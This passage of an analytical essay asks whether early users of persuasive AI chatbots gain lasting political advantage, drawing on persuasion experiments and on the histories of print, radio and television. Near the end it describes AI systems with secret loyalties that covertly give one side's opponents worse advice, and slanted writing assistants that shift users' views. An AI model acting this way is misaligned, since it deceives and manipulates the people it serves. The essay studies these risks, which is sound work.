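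People who chose their own articles became harder to persuade after reading only a little. Those who had first read the case for government insurance picked about one more article for it than against it in each session. By the end they were more certain of their opinion, and they rated the opposing articles as less effective than the control group rated the articles it read.

An early adopter can gain from a short lead by using its chatbot to change what people read next, even if the conversation's direct effect doesn't last for months. In the experiment on X's feed, people similarly kept following accounts that the algorithm had shown them.

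A rival can prevent this by speaking early. Druckman and colleagues gave some participants both arguments in the first session, and those people later chose articles evenly from the two sides. An opposition party without a good chatbot might therefore do better to reply immediately with the tools it has than to wait for a chatbot as good as its rival's.

The side that repeated its argument had ten articles and its opponent had two, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a rival replied just as often. It also lasted only three weeks and used an issue that Americans had been arguing about for more than a year. Druckman and colleagues suspected that people would look for less information on less prominent issues, which would reduce the first argument's advantage. If they were right, that is another reason to expect an early adopter's gains to be short-lived in obscure contests.

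### Preparing people for persuasion

Someone who expects an opponent's argument can prepare people for it. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire compared this to vaccination and called it inoculation. He tested beliefs that people had rarely heard questioned, such as the value of brushing your teeth after meals. Participants who read weak arguments against a belief, along with answers to them, later resisted a stronger attack better than those who had read only arguments supporting the belief.

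Early adopters and their rivals can both use inoculation. The first party with a good chatbot could use it to take supporters through the other side's likely arguments before the other side has a similar tool. The rival party could prepare its supporters for the chatbot, but it would have to guess which arguments each person would get from it.

A general warning does not require this guesswork. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise only one side of an issue. A chatbot then tried to change participants' opinions, on housing policy in the first experiment and on one of 15 political questions in the second. Among 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%, with a margin of error of roughly 11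 percentage points. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference.

Those results come from a preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and they conflict with some other findings. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them had no detectable effect. That estimate is fairly uncertain, ranging from a weakening of about 6 points to a strengthening of 2.5.

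The topic may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand expected that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. The wording of the warning may also matter. People who know only that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can still find its evidence convincing, but reading that it may leave out half of the evidence is a reason to give the rest less weight.

If the larger effect holds up outside surveys, a rival could use a general warning to halve the early adopter's persuasion edge long before it had a chatbot of its own. But the warning would also make voters more wary of the rival's chatbot when it arrived. A party that expected to catch up within a few months might prefer to leave the warning to newspapers or election officials, who would have to reach voters before the early adopter's chatbot did.

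### Whether the truth wins

In 2020, Kokotajlo thought it improbable that the side with the better case would win once both sides could argue equally well, since two decades of the internet did not seem to have had that effect. He thought it might still happen in some fields if people set the right rules for debate.

The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica worked out what such rules would have to include. An example from their 2011 paper *Bayesian Persuasion* shows what can happen without competition. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor can choose how to investigate but has to report the result honestly. She chooses a method that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge fully understands the method but still convicts all 60, because each is as likely to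 be guilty as innocent.

Now suppose that a defence lawyer can also order tests. She orders a conclusive test of the 60 incriminated defendants, which clears the 30 who are innocent, so the judge convicts only the guilty. This happens even if neither lawyer cares about the truth, because the defence gains by revealing what the prosecutor left out.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, under certain conditions, adding persuaders or making their interests more opposed cannot reduce the information revealed. Each persuader must be able to reveal, at no cost, anything its rivals leave out. No persuader may know the truth before choosing what to investigate, or lie about what the investigation finds. The audience must see everything the persuaders reveal and draw correct conclusions from it.

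Election campaigns don't meet most of these conditions. A voter who talks with one party's chatbot may never talk with the other's. Finding out the truth costs money, and a campaign can conceal an inconvenient answer. Chatbots also make false claims, and in the British experiments these persuaded people about as well as true ones.

Formal debates come closer to a contest between rivals with the same tools. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to factual questions on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

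The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In another experiment, people talked with a single AI that defended one answer, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). That AI defended the right answer in some conversations and the wrong one in others, so it probably misled about as many people as it helped.

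The debate result supports the idea that competition helps the truth, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The gain also didn't clearly carry over to a related question that the debate had not covered. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged 70.1% of disputed factual claims correctly after a debate, and debate again worked better than a single AI adviser.

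Carro and colleagues also set up panels of judges, many of them made up of AI models. On panels of similar judges, those who started in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started in a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. On more varied panels, the opposite happened. Discussion among people who think alike could therefore undo some of what a debate achieves.

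It is also unclear how much of the truth's advantage comes from the evidence and how much from the AI's training. Companies train their models to be truthful, which may make them worse at defending falsehoods. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an effect of this kind. If training is why the right answer did better, a campaign could remove the advantage by retraining an open-weight model. Even if two parties rented the same model, one would have an advantage if the model's training had made it better at arguing for that party.

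Many political questions have no correct answer. Evidence can show roughly what a carbon tax would do to emissions and fuel bills, but it can't settle how much weight to give each. If both sides had equally good AI tools, they might correct each other's false claims, but the vote could still go either way.

### Values that people already find attractive

One reader of Kokotajlo's 2020 post suggested instead that the side promoting more attractive values would usually have an advantage, because people are easier to persuade of some values than others. Attractive values have had a long time to spread, so most of them are probably common already. On this account, better persuasion tools would mostly strengthen familiar values. A group that wanted people to devote their lives to making paperclips would do badly, because every rival would have something more appealing to offer.

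Kokotajlo agreed about the paperclips, but he doubted that ideas adapt fast enough for the rest of the argument to hold. If technology changes quickly, the values that spread best under the new conditions may not be the ones common today. He also pointed out that few conflicts have a pure winner and loser. Two movements could each use the most effective appeals available and still end up in a society that neither wanted.

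He saw no reason to assume that attractive values are good ones either. He was somewhat more hopeful about factual beliefs, because reality can correct them. Someone who believes that a new tax will halve petrol prices can eventually check the price, but experience does not refute a value so directly.

The reader's argument is a serious objection to the idea that early adopters gain a lasting advantage. If rivals with the same tools always bring the public back to the position it finds most attractive, an early adopter with an unpopular cause loses the support it gained. One with a popular cause keeps its supporters, but it would probably have won them without being first.

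There is only indirect evidence on whether a political position can recover from a bad start. In Salganik and Watts's music experiment, the very best songs recovered from a falsely low ranking, but most songs did not. If political positions behave similarly, only those with much more appeal than their rivals can rely on recovering.

The reader also warned that a change in values may be hard to undo, because people who have adopted new values don't want to return to their old ones. A rival with an equal tool can reach the same people, but it has to persuade them to want something they no longer want. Kunievsky's cost function leaves this out because it is the same for shifts in either direction.

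### The side with more money

If two parties have the same model, the richer one can still talk with more people, because most of the cost is in finding people willing to talk.

Repetition helped the first side in the health care experiment, where the two arguments were equally strong. It seems to help less when one argument is stronger. Chong and Druckman found in 2007 that a strong frame had more influence than a weak one, even when people read the weak one several times. Money should therefore matter most when the arguments are evenly matched. Equal access to AI may make evenly matched arguments more common, because a good chatbot can find a reasonable case for almost any position.

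A larger budget would also bring diminishing returns, because campaigns would start with the people who are easiest to reach and persuade, and each later person would cost more. If the cost rises with the square of the shift in opinion, a party with four times its rival's budget can shift opinion only twice as far.

The resulting lead may also be small. If one party talks with 3% of voters a month, its poorer rival talks with 1%, and opposing conversations cancel out, the richer party gains as much as an unopposed campaign that talks with 2%. In the decay model, the unopposed campaign's lead levelled off at about 1.3 points.

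The richer party would keep that lead only as long as it outspent its rival, no matter which of them had used AI first.

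## What print, radio and television gave their first users

No study has tracked the effects of a conversation with an AI for more than ten months. Print, radio and television have records spanning decades or centuries. Each let some people reach an audience sooner or more effectively than their opponents could. For each medium, it matters who first used it to persuade, how long they had it to themselves, what it changed, and whether their advantage lasted once rivals used it too.

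Most of the evidence compares places that received a message with similar places that did not. Because audiences differ so much in size, economists often convert the difference in votes into a persuasion rate. This is the share of the audience that the message won over, leaving out those who would have voted that way anyway:

persuasion rate = (difference in vote share ÷ difference in audience share) ÷ share of voters not already on that side

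Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of people who listen to a station is 10 percentage points higher in towns with a good signal, that its candidate's vote share is 1 point higher there, and that half of all voters would have backed him anyway. The persuasion rate is then (0.01 ÷ 0.10) ÷ 0.5, or 20%. A broadcaster can therefore persuade a fifth of the listeners who would not otherwise have backed its candidate and still raise his vote share by only 1 point.

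### Printing presses that nobody controlled

Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. He and his assistants were the only Europeans printing this way for about a decade, but they printed for customers and had no cause of their own to promote. Being first was not especially profitable either. According to *Print and the Reformation* (2017), early printers produced many thousands more copies than they could sell.

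The Catholic Church was one of the printers' biggest early customers. It ordered church ordinances, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which promised relief from punishment for sins. Sixty of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press by 1500. The Church had been using print for roughly 60 years when Martin Luther, its most successful opponent, published his complaints about it in 1517.

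Luther's supporters and opponents both had access to presses, but for a few years his side was much better at using them. Luther wrote in German, while scholars wrote in Latin, and his supporters favoured pamphlets of about eight pages that someone could read aloud to people who couldn't read. His 30 publications between 1517 and 1520 sold over 300,000 copies. Pettegree and Hall, in *The reformation and the book*, find that Luther's supporters dominated German presses in his first years as a public figure, though they doubt that the same was true elsewhere in Europe.

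Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether presses helped Protestantism to spread. Printers went where people bought books, often large towns and the seats of bishops, and bishops' towns tended to stay Catholic. So although European cities that had a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant, this simple comparison doesn't show that presses hindered Protestantism.

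Rubin therefore adjusted for population, bishops, universities, trade links and several other differences. He also adjusted for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, and from Zürich, where the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli was based. After these adjustments, towns with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 than towns without one, and 11.0 points more likely by 1600. There was no clear difference in 1530, which is odd if pamphlets mattered most at the start.

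Rubin could not adjust for how many people in each town could read before printing arrived, so he used each town's distance from Mainz to get around this. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for the metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz roughly in circles. Rubin first estimated how much being near Mainz raised a town's chance of having a press. He then tested whether towns with a higher predicted chance were more likely to turn Protestant.

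This method, which economists call an instrumental variable, requires that a town's distance from Mainz affected its religion only through printing. In support of that assumption, Rubin found that distance from Mainz did not predict whether a town had a bishop, governed itself, or grew quickly.

| Year | How much likelier press towns were to be Protestant (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1530 | 52.1 |
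| 1560 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 28.7 |

The estimate for 1560 is more than four times as large as the one without the Mainz method. Rubin argues that the Church's own heavy use of printing hid the effect in the smaller estimate. That is plausible, but the size of the result still depends on the assumption about Mainz. When he used another statistical technique, the estimate for 1600 turned negative and was too uncertain to interpret. It is reasonable to conclude that presses helped the early Reformation, but not that they made a town 52 percentage points more likely to convert.

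If the estimates are right, the early press towns' advantage shrank by 45% in 70 years. At that rate it would halve in about 80 years, whereas the slower-fading part of a chatbot's effect halves in about six months. But Rubin measured towns' religions, and a town that accepted the Reformation usually abolished the clergy's privileges and confiscated or destroyed the Church's property. People born there later grew up Protestant whether or not they ever saw a pamphlet. The gap could also shrink without any early town returning to Catholicism, because other towns converted later.

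The number of printers in a city may also have mattered. Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* studied what printers in European cities produced between 1454 and 1600. Competition among a city's printers predicted what they printed, and cities that printed more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions.

Cities with competing printers might have been more open to new ideas anyway, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at what happened after a printer died, since the timing of a death is unlikely to depend on a town's religious sympathies. An earlier paper by Dittmar, *New media, competition and growth*, had followed more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities. When an owner died young, his firm's output fell sharply, but new firms moved in, and the city had more competition and more printing for a long time afterwards. A town's only printer could refuse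 Luther's pamphlets if he depended on the bishop for work, but in a town with three or four printers, one would probably print them.

Catholics responded with their own printing. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) shows that religious printing in German rose sharply right after 1517 in Catholic printing cities too, although it rose more in Protestant ones. Cologne, one of the main centres of German printing, stayed Catholic. Many Austrian towns had become Protestant by 1560 but returned to Catholicism by the end of the century.

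In most of Germany, rivals who copied Luther's methods did not reverse his gains. Where they did recover ground, they also relied on force. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555.

### German radio before and after January 1933

A country needed only a few radio transmitters, so a government could control all of them. German broadcasting began in 1923, and regulations kept politics off the air from 1926 to 1928. In 1929, nationalist parties organised a referendum against Germany's First World War reparations. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy at the time, responded by broadcasting political news and speeches slanted in its favour. It gave the Nazis and Communists almost no airtime.

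This arrangement lasted a little over three years. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) counted only four times that Nazis had spoken on the radio before Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Nazis spoke 28 times during the five-week election campaign that followed. Hitler, who had never been on the radio before, made 16 of those broadcasts.

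To measure radio's effect on votes, the researchers calculated signal strength in each of 958 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the terrain. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception. Comparing changes rules out permanent differences between districts, such as those between cities and villages, as the cause. They also checked political outcomes from before the stations carried political news and found that radio had no effect on them.

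| Election | Who controlled political radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Weimar government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Radio lowered the Nazi vote share by about 4 percentage points in 1930 and raised it by about 3 in 1933. The Nazis would probably have become a major party either way. The Weimar government's early use of radio did not protect it once it lost the transmitters, and five weeks of Nazi broadcasts reversed the effect. The government had made the takeover easier in 1932 by putting the regional stations under the Interior Ministry and ordering them to carry a daily hour of speeches by ministers.

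The 1933 election was not fair. The Nazis arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings, which probably affected the result more than radio did. But these arrests and attacks explain the difference between well-covered and poorly covered districts only if they were more common where the radio signal was stronger. The Nazis also aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio, so 2.9 points may understate the effect the same broadcasts could have had with a larger audience.

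Even complete control of radio had limits. In the later 1930s, Nazi broadcasts led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and to write anti-Semitic letters to a party newspaper. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether a town had attacked its Jews during the Black Death in 1348–1350. In places without that history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect, perhaps because they convinced listeners that the regime was worse than they had thought.

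### A radio priest who rented his airtime

In the United States, Father Charles Coughlin was one of the first people to build a mass political following by radio. He was a Catholic priest near Detroit who began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics during the Depression. By the mid-1930s, he had about 30 million weekly listeners and received more than 10,000 letters a day. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, but by 1936 he was calling Roosevelt a liar and had helped found a third party to oppose him.

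Coughlin competed on radio with Roosevelt, who was also a gifted broadcaster and began his "fireside chats" in 1933. Any effect Coughlin's programme had therefore came despite a rival who had the same tool and the authority of the presidency.

In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Wang (2021) estimated this effect from the strength of Coughlin's signal in each county. Stations might have chosen to broadcast in places that already disliked Roosevelt, so Wang calculated how strong the signal would have been over flat land and adjusted for that. The remaining differences in signal strength depend on hills and mountains between the transmitter and the county.

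Where Coughlin's signal was one standard deviation stronger (a measure of how much it typically varied between counties), Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was 2.4 percentage points lower. Exposure to network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect. In an interview on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with about 11% for Fox News and 6% to 20% in most studies of news media.

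Coughlin's listeners heard the same voice every Sunday for years, and many wrote to him as if they knew him. His unusually high persuasion rate fits Beth Barnes's argument that people change their minds through long contact with someone they trust. It doesn't prove her argument, since his rare talent and the unusual desperation of Americans in the Depression could also explain the rate.

Father Charles Coughlin lost his radio audience because other people owned the stations. CBS dropped him in 1931, and he then bought airtime from individual stations. In late 1939, the broadcasters' association barred stations from discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes. Hardly any station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940.

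The effect on his listeners outlasted the programme. Wang found that the same difference in signal strength was associated with about 3 percentage points less support for Roosevelt in both 1940 and 1944. Counties with a stronger signal also bought 17% fewer war bonds per person in 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote dropped sharply after Roosevelt died in 1945, which suggests that much of the lasting effect was listeners' dislike of Roosevelt himself. A smaller effect persisted for another two decades.

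Coughlin himself gained little from this. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, and the third party's candidate received about 2% of the vote. In 1942, Coughlin's superiors in the Church ordered him to give up politics or the priesthood, and he returned to his parish.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Rwanda's Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) shows what a broadcaster can do in a short period without an effective rival. Extremists from the Hutu majority set the station up in July 1993. During the genocide of April to July 1994, in which at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority died, the station urged Hutus to kill Tutsis and told them the authorities would not punish them.

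Few Rwandans had television or read newspapers. The only national station besides RTLM, the government's Radio Rwanda, was less extreme, but listeners trusted it less. Grzyb's opinion article *The media's role in Genocide Against Tutsi is still contested* adds that the United Nations mission could have broadcast against RTLM, but its radio equipment never reached the country. RTLM therefore had about a year with no strong opponent on the air.

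Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used hills as Wang did, comparing Rwandan villages that could receive the station with villages where hills happened to block the signal. He measured participation by the number of people prosecuted for violence in each village, about 509,000 in all. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage went with 12% to 13% more participation. He estimates that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of the total. Radio Rwanda's signal had no such effect.

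Much of the station's influence seems to have spread from person to person. When more people in neighbouring villages had reception, more people joined militias, even in villages that had no reception themselves. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that this indirect influence drew about 16,000 people into militia violence, compared with 6,000 through direct reception.

Other researchers dispute how much the station mattered. Straus, in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), examined when and where people could hear RTLM and what it broadcast, and interviewed perpetrators. He rejected the common view that the station was a primary cause of the genocide, though he accepted that it set off some attacks and encouraged some local leaders. An estimate of 10% is compatible with his conclusion, since it implies that 90% of participants would have taken part without the station.

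Danning makes a more basic objection in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*: people in a village with a signal don't necessarily listen to the radio. A researcher needs to know a country's habits well before using signal coverage to measure listening. If few people in the covered villages had radios, either a small number of listeners had a very large influence on others, or something else about those villages explains the violence. The evidence of spillovers favours the first explanation but isn't conclusive.

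Danning announced his article on the website of FIRE, an American free-speech group, under the title *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. The announcement draws a broader conclusion than a dispute about one country can support.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was persuasion. Listeners learned from the broadcasts that the government wanted the killings and would protect the killers, which could have changed their behavior without changing their beliefs. RTLM's lead lasted only a year, though the killings did permanent harm. It ended in July 1994, when a Tutsi-led rebel army drove RTLM's backers from power and the station went off the air.

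### Latecomers and owners in television

CNN, the first all-news cable channel in the United States, began in 1980. Fox News didn't start until 1996, but it was the first such channel to build a large conservative audience.

Cable companies added Fox News town by town, and by November 2000 it was available in about 20% of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this gradual spread to estimate the channel's effect on voting. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox was available. The paper estimates that this amounted to about 200,000 votes nationally. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the election, by 537 votes.

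In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to estimate how Fox News affected voting. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, and cable companies assigned the numbers for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 percentage points higher.

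They then built a model of how viewers choose channels and change their views. In it, Fox added about half a point to the Republican presidential vote in 2000 and more than 6 points in 2008. These larger figures are simulations and depend on the model's assumptions, but the increase is the opposite of what one would expect if a first user's gain faded when rivals arrived. During those years, its rival MSNBC moved left and competed for viewers as a liberal alternative. Fox's estimated influence still grew, because more people watched it and its coverage became more conservative. In the model, Fox was also better at persuading Democrats than MSNBC was at persuading Republicans.

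In Russia, the latecomer was NTV, a private channel. The state had run television for decades, and in 1999 NTV was the only national channel independent of the government. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared areas that could receive NTV before the 1999 parliamentary election with areas that could not. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and after the researchers adjusted for differences between areas, the remaining variation in its signal was close to random.

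Where NTV was available, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower and the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher. The state's long head start had not protected it from one independent competitor. But NTV's owner lost the channel to the state-controlled company Gazprom in 2001, too soon to turn this influence into a lasting advantage.

Italy provides the best evidence that early exposure can have lasting effects. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial channels spread across the country in the early 1980s and reached nearly everyone by the end of the decade. They carried entertainment and almost no news until the early 1990s. Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994.

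*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's television channels before 1985 with otherwise similar towns that received them later. The early towns gave Berlusconi's party about 1 percentage point more of the vote in 1994, and some advantage remained through five elections, up to 2008. By then, the later towns had had the channels for about twenty years.

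The channels were not arguing for Berlusconi in the early 1980s, when he had no party. Durante and colleagues found the effect mainly among the very young and the elderly, who had watched the most. Those who had watched as children later did worse on literacy and numeracy tests, and the researchers suggest that this made them more receptive to simple populist language. If so, a rival's later broadcasts could not easily have reversed the change in the towns that received the channels early. Those towns later gave more support to another populist party as well, so Berlusconi shared part of the advantage.

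### Cambridge Analytica's claims

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, claimed to have a similar head start in online advertising. It said it could predict voters' personalities from their Facebook activity and design advertisements to suit them. In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data for the firm through a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also gathered information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data collection could have affected up to 87 million people.

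Cambridge Analytica did obtain the data, and the US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the firm had deceived the people whose data it collected. There is no good evidence that it won many votes with the data. Ted Cruz's presidential campaign hired the firm, but Cruz lost the 2016 Republican nomination to Donald Trump. Trump's campaign then hired the firm too, but his staff said they had relied on the Republican Party's voter data instead of personality profiles.

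Britain's Information Commissioner examined Cambridge Analytica's seized computers and reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used widely available methods. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for the general public than for the people whose data it had used to build them, and some employees doubted the predictions worked. The Commissioner also found that the firm had played no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

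Its data were hard for rivals to copy. In 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting information about users' friends, so a competitor could no longer get the same data a year or two later. This gave it a lead over rivals, but the data added little to its ability to persuade. Personalising a chatbot's messages hardly helped in the British experiments either.

### Whether control mattered more than an early start

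If being early mattered most, the first persuader to use each medium should have gained the most from it. The table compares these first users with those who decided what each medium carried.

| Medium | Earliest important user | Who decided what it carried | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print in Germany | Catholic Church | Many separate printers | Luther's supporters |
| Political radio in Germany | Weimar government | The government of the day | Whoever was in government |
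| American political radio | Coughlin and Roosevelt, among others | Station owners | Coughlin, until stations refused him |
| American cable news | CNN | Each channel's owner | Republicans, through Fox News |
| Russian television | The state | The state, except on NTV | The opposition, where people could watch NTV |
| Italian commercial television | Berlusconi | Berlusconi | Berlusconi |

In print, cable news and Russian television, the largest measured gain went to a later user, not the first. Italy is the only case where the earliest user, Berlusconi, clearly kept an advantage for decades. He also owned the channels, so this case can't show whether his advantage came from being early or from ownership.

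Weimar Germany best separates the effect of radio itself from the effect of controlling it. The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same in January and March 1933, but the effect of radio reversed when a new government took control of it. That government also controlled the police, but police powers applied throughout the country, while the estimate of radio's effect compares places with good and poor reception.

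Control was not enough, however. The Russian government still controlled the other national channels, yet NTV alone lowered its vote share by almost 9 points where people could watch it. Control seems to help most when no other channel reaches the same people.

Unlike radio, print had no one controlling access to it, and this helped the side whose pamphlets people most wanted to buy. AI models are like presses, since almost anyone can rent or download one. The assistants that people already consult are more like radio stations, because a campaign that reaches its audience through them depends on the companies that run them, as Coughlin depended on the stations.

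These cases are few, and researchers did not choose them at random. Economists study Coughlin because he had 30 million listeners. They would have had little to measure if a priest had bought airtime in 1930 and attracted nobody, so the published record probably exaggerates how much an early start usually helps. Cambridge Analytica is the one apparent failure here, and it is well known only because of the scandal over its data.

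The comparisons between places also miss any effect a medium had on a whole country. If Nazi broadcasts frightened politicians in Berlin, or if people in areas without a signal read about them in newspapers, the difference between districts would not include those effects, and the estimates could be too low. The estimates also usually show what exposure to a medium did, not how much worse its user would have done by starting a few years later. Only the Italian study compares early and late exposure directly.

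Print, radio and television also sent everyone the same message and did not let the speaker answer each person's objections. But rivals could read or hear that message too. Roosevelt's staff could listen to Coughlin's Sunday broadcast and prepare a reply the next day. Preparing a reply is much harder when a chatbot talks with voters in private.

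## How temporary influence could become lasting control

Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within a year. An early adopter that wants lasting influence has to use that effect to gain something more durable before it fades. This might be users and money that keep its tools ahead, control of the assistants people consult, an office with power over the rules, or, in the extreme case, control of the state.

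### Money and data

Kokotajlo (2020) argues that followers bring a group money and data, which improve its persuasion tools and attract more followers. Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns, where a product becomes more valuable to the next user as more people use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) worked out what happens when two such products compete.

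In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order, choose product A or product B, and keep it for good. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each choice makes the chosen product a little better for everyone who comes later. People follow their own taste as long as the two products have similar numbers of users. But if A happens to get far enough ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

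Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. People get a benefit of 10 from the product they naturally prefer and 8 from the other, and each earlier user of a product adds 0.1 to its benefit. The difference in taste is worth 2 points, so once a product leads by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 users, new users choose it even if they naturally prefer the other.

Until one product has such a lead, the gap between them rises or falls by one user at random, like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses. If a product starts h users ahead, its chance of eventually winning every new user is:

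(21 + h) / 42

Suppose that a rival enters with a product just as good as the early adopter's.

| Early adopter's lead when the rival enters | Chance that it wins the market |
|---|---|
| No lead | 50% |
| 5 users | 62% |
| 10 users | 74% |
| 15 users | 86% |
| 21 users | 100% |

A small head start can therefore decide the outcome, but only if each user improves the product substantially. If each user added 0.01 instead of 0.1, only a lead of more than 200 users would outweigh taste, and a 10-user head start would raise the chance of winning to only about 52%.

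Expectations can strengthen the loop. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) notes that people's beliefs about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. For example, a party may raise more money just because donors expect it to win.

Training on records of past conversations made models only modestly more persuasive in the 2025 British experiments, and the gains were especially small for commercial models. If each additional record helps less than the last, the feedback loop weakens as records accumulate. Arthur accepts that two products can share a market when their returns level off.

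People can also switch chatbots every month, but in the model they never switch. Most people probably choose an assistant for help with work or study, so success at political persuasion may bring a company few customers. The company could still make money from persuasion in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to buy things, and the same ability could be used to sell subscriptions.

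Economists disagree about how often increasing returns leave people with an inferior product. Their best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout was partly meant to stop an early typewriter from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in the 1980s that QWERTY won because typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew them, and learners chose QWERTY because offices used it. In his account, this kept people from switching to the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, which Arthur describes as reportedly 35% faster.

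Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the tests behind such claims were unreliable. They cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%, and tests suggesting that it would never pay to retrain typists. Puffert thinks the dispute over QWERTY's original success depends on who taught people to type. David showed that independent schools taught QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that makers of other keyboards could have offered their own lessons, but did not argue that those makers had done so.

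A later argument by Liebowitz and Margolis applies more directly to AI companies. A rival that owns a better product can sell it below cost until enough people use it. In another of Puffert's examples, product A gives its first user a benefit of 10, which rises by 0.1 with each additional user, while B starts at 4 but rises by 0.3. Without intervention, everyone chooses A, although B would be much better once enough people used it.

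B's owner would have to compensate its first 20 users for the difference, at a total cost of 63 in the same units. If it waited until A had 50 users, the cost would more than triple, to about 207, but a rich company might still pay it.

First movers in business also have a mixed record. In their review *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery found that pioneers can benefit from better technology, from taking scarce assets first, and from customers' reluctance to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer cheaply and learn from its mistakes.

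Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage* (2005) that a first mover is most likely to gain a lasting advantage when the technology and the market both change slowly, and that the advantage is hard to keep when the technology changes quickly. AI models improve so fast that being first to use one gives little lasting protection. An audience is scarce and loses value more slowly, so Barnes's companion program is again a more likely source of lasting advantage than Kokotajlo's better tools.

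### Control of the assistant

A company that supplies an AI assistant can use it to influence politics without winning a contest between campaigns. As Hackenburg and colleagues warned, the company can decide which positions its models will argue for, even if all its customers have equal access to them.

A supplier could also favor one side without refusing to serve the other. Forethought describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which would serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Such a system could give its owner's opponents poor strategic advice or do their work slightly worse. A campaign manager who received a mediocre plan would have trouble telling sabotage from an ordinary weak answer.

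Experiments show that a slanted writing assistant can change its user's opinions even without open argument. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts in two experiments with about 2,600 people, on subjects such as the death penalty. Telling people that the assistant was biased did not remove the effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand found that a warning about chatbots halved the chatbots' influence. People may find it easier to resist an argument than a sentence they have just accepted as their own. Both writing studies measured opinions right after the task, so these shifts may fade as quickly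 as those from conversations.

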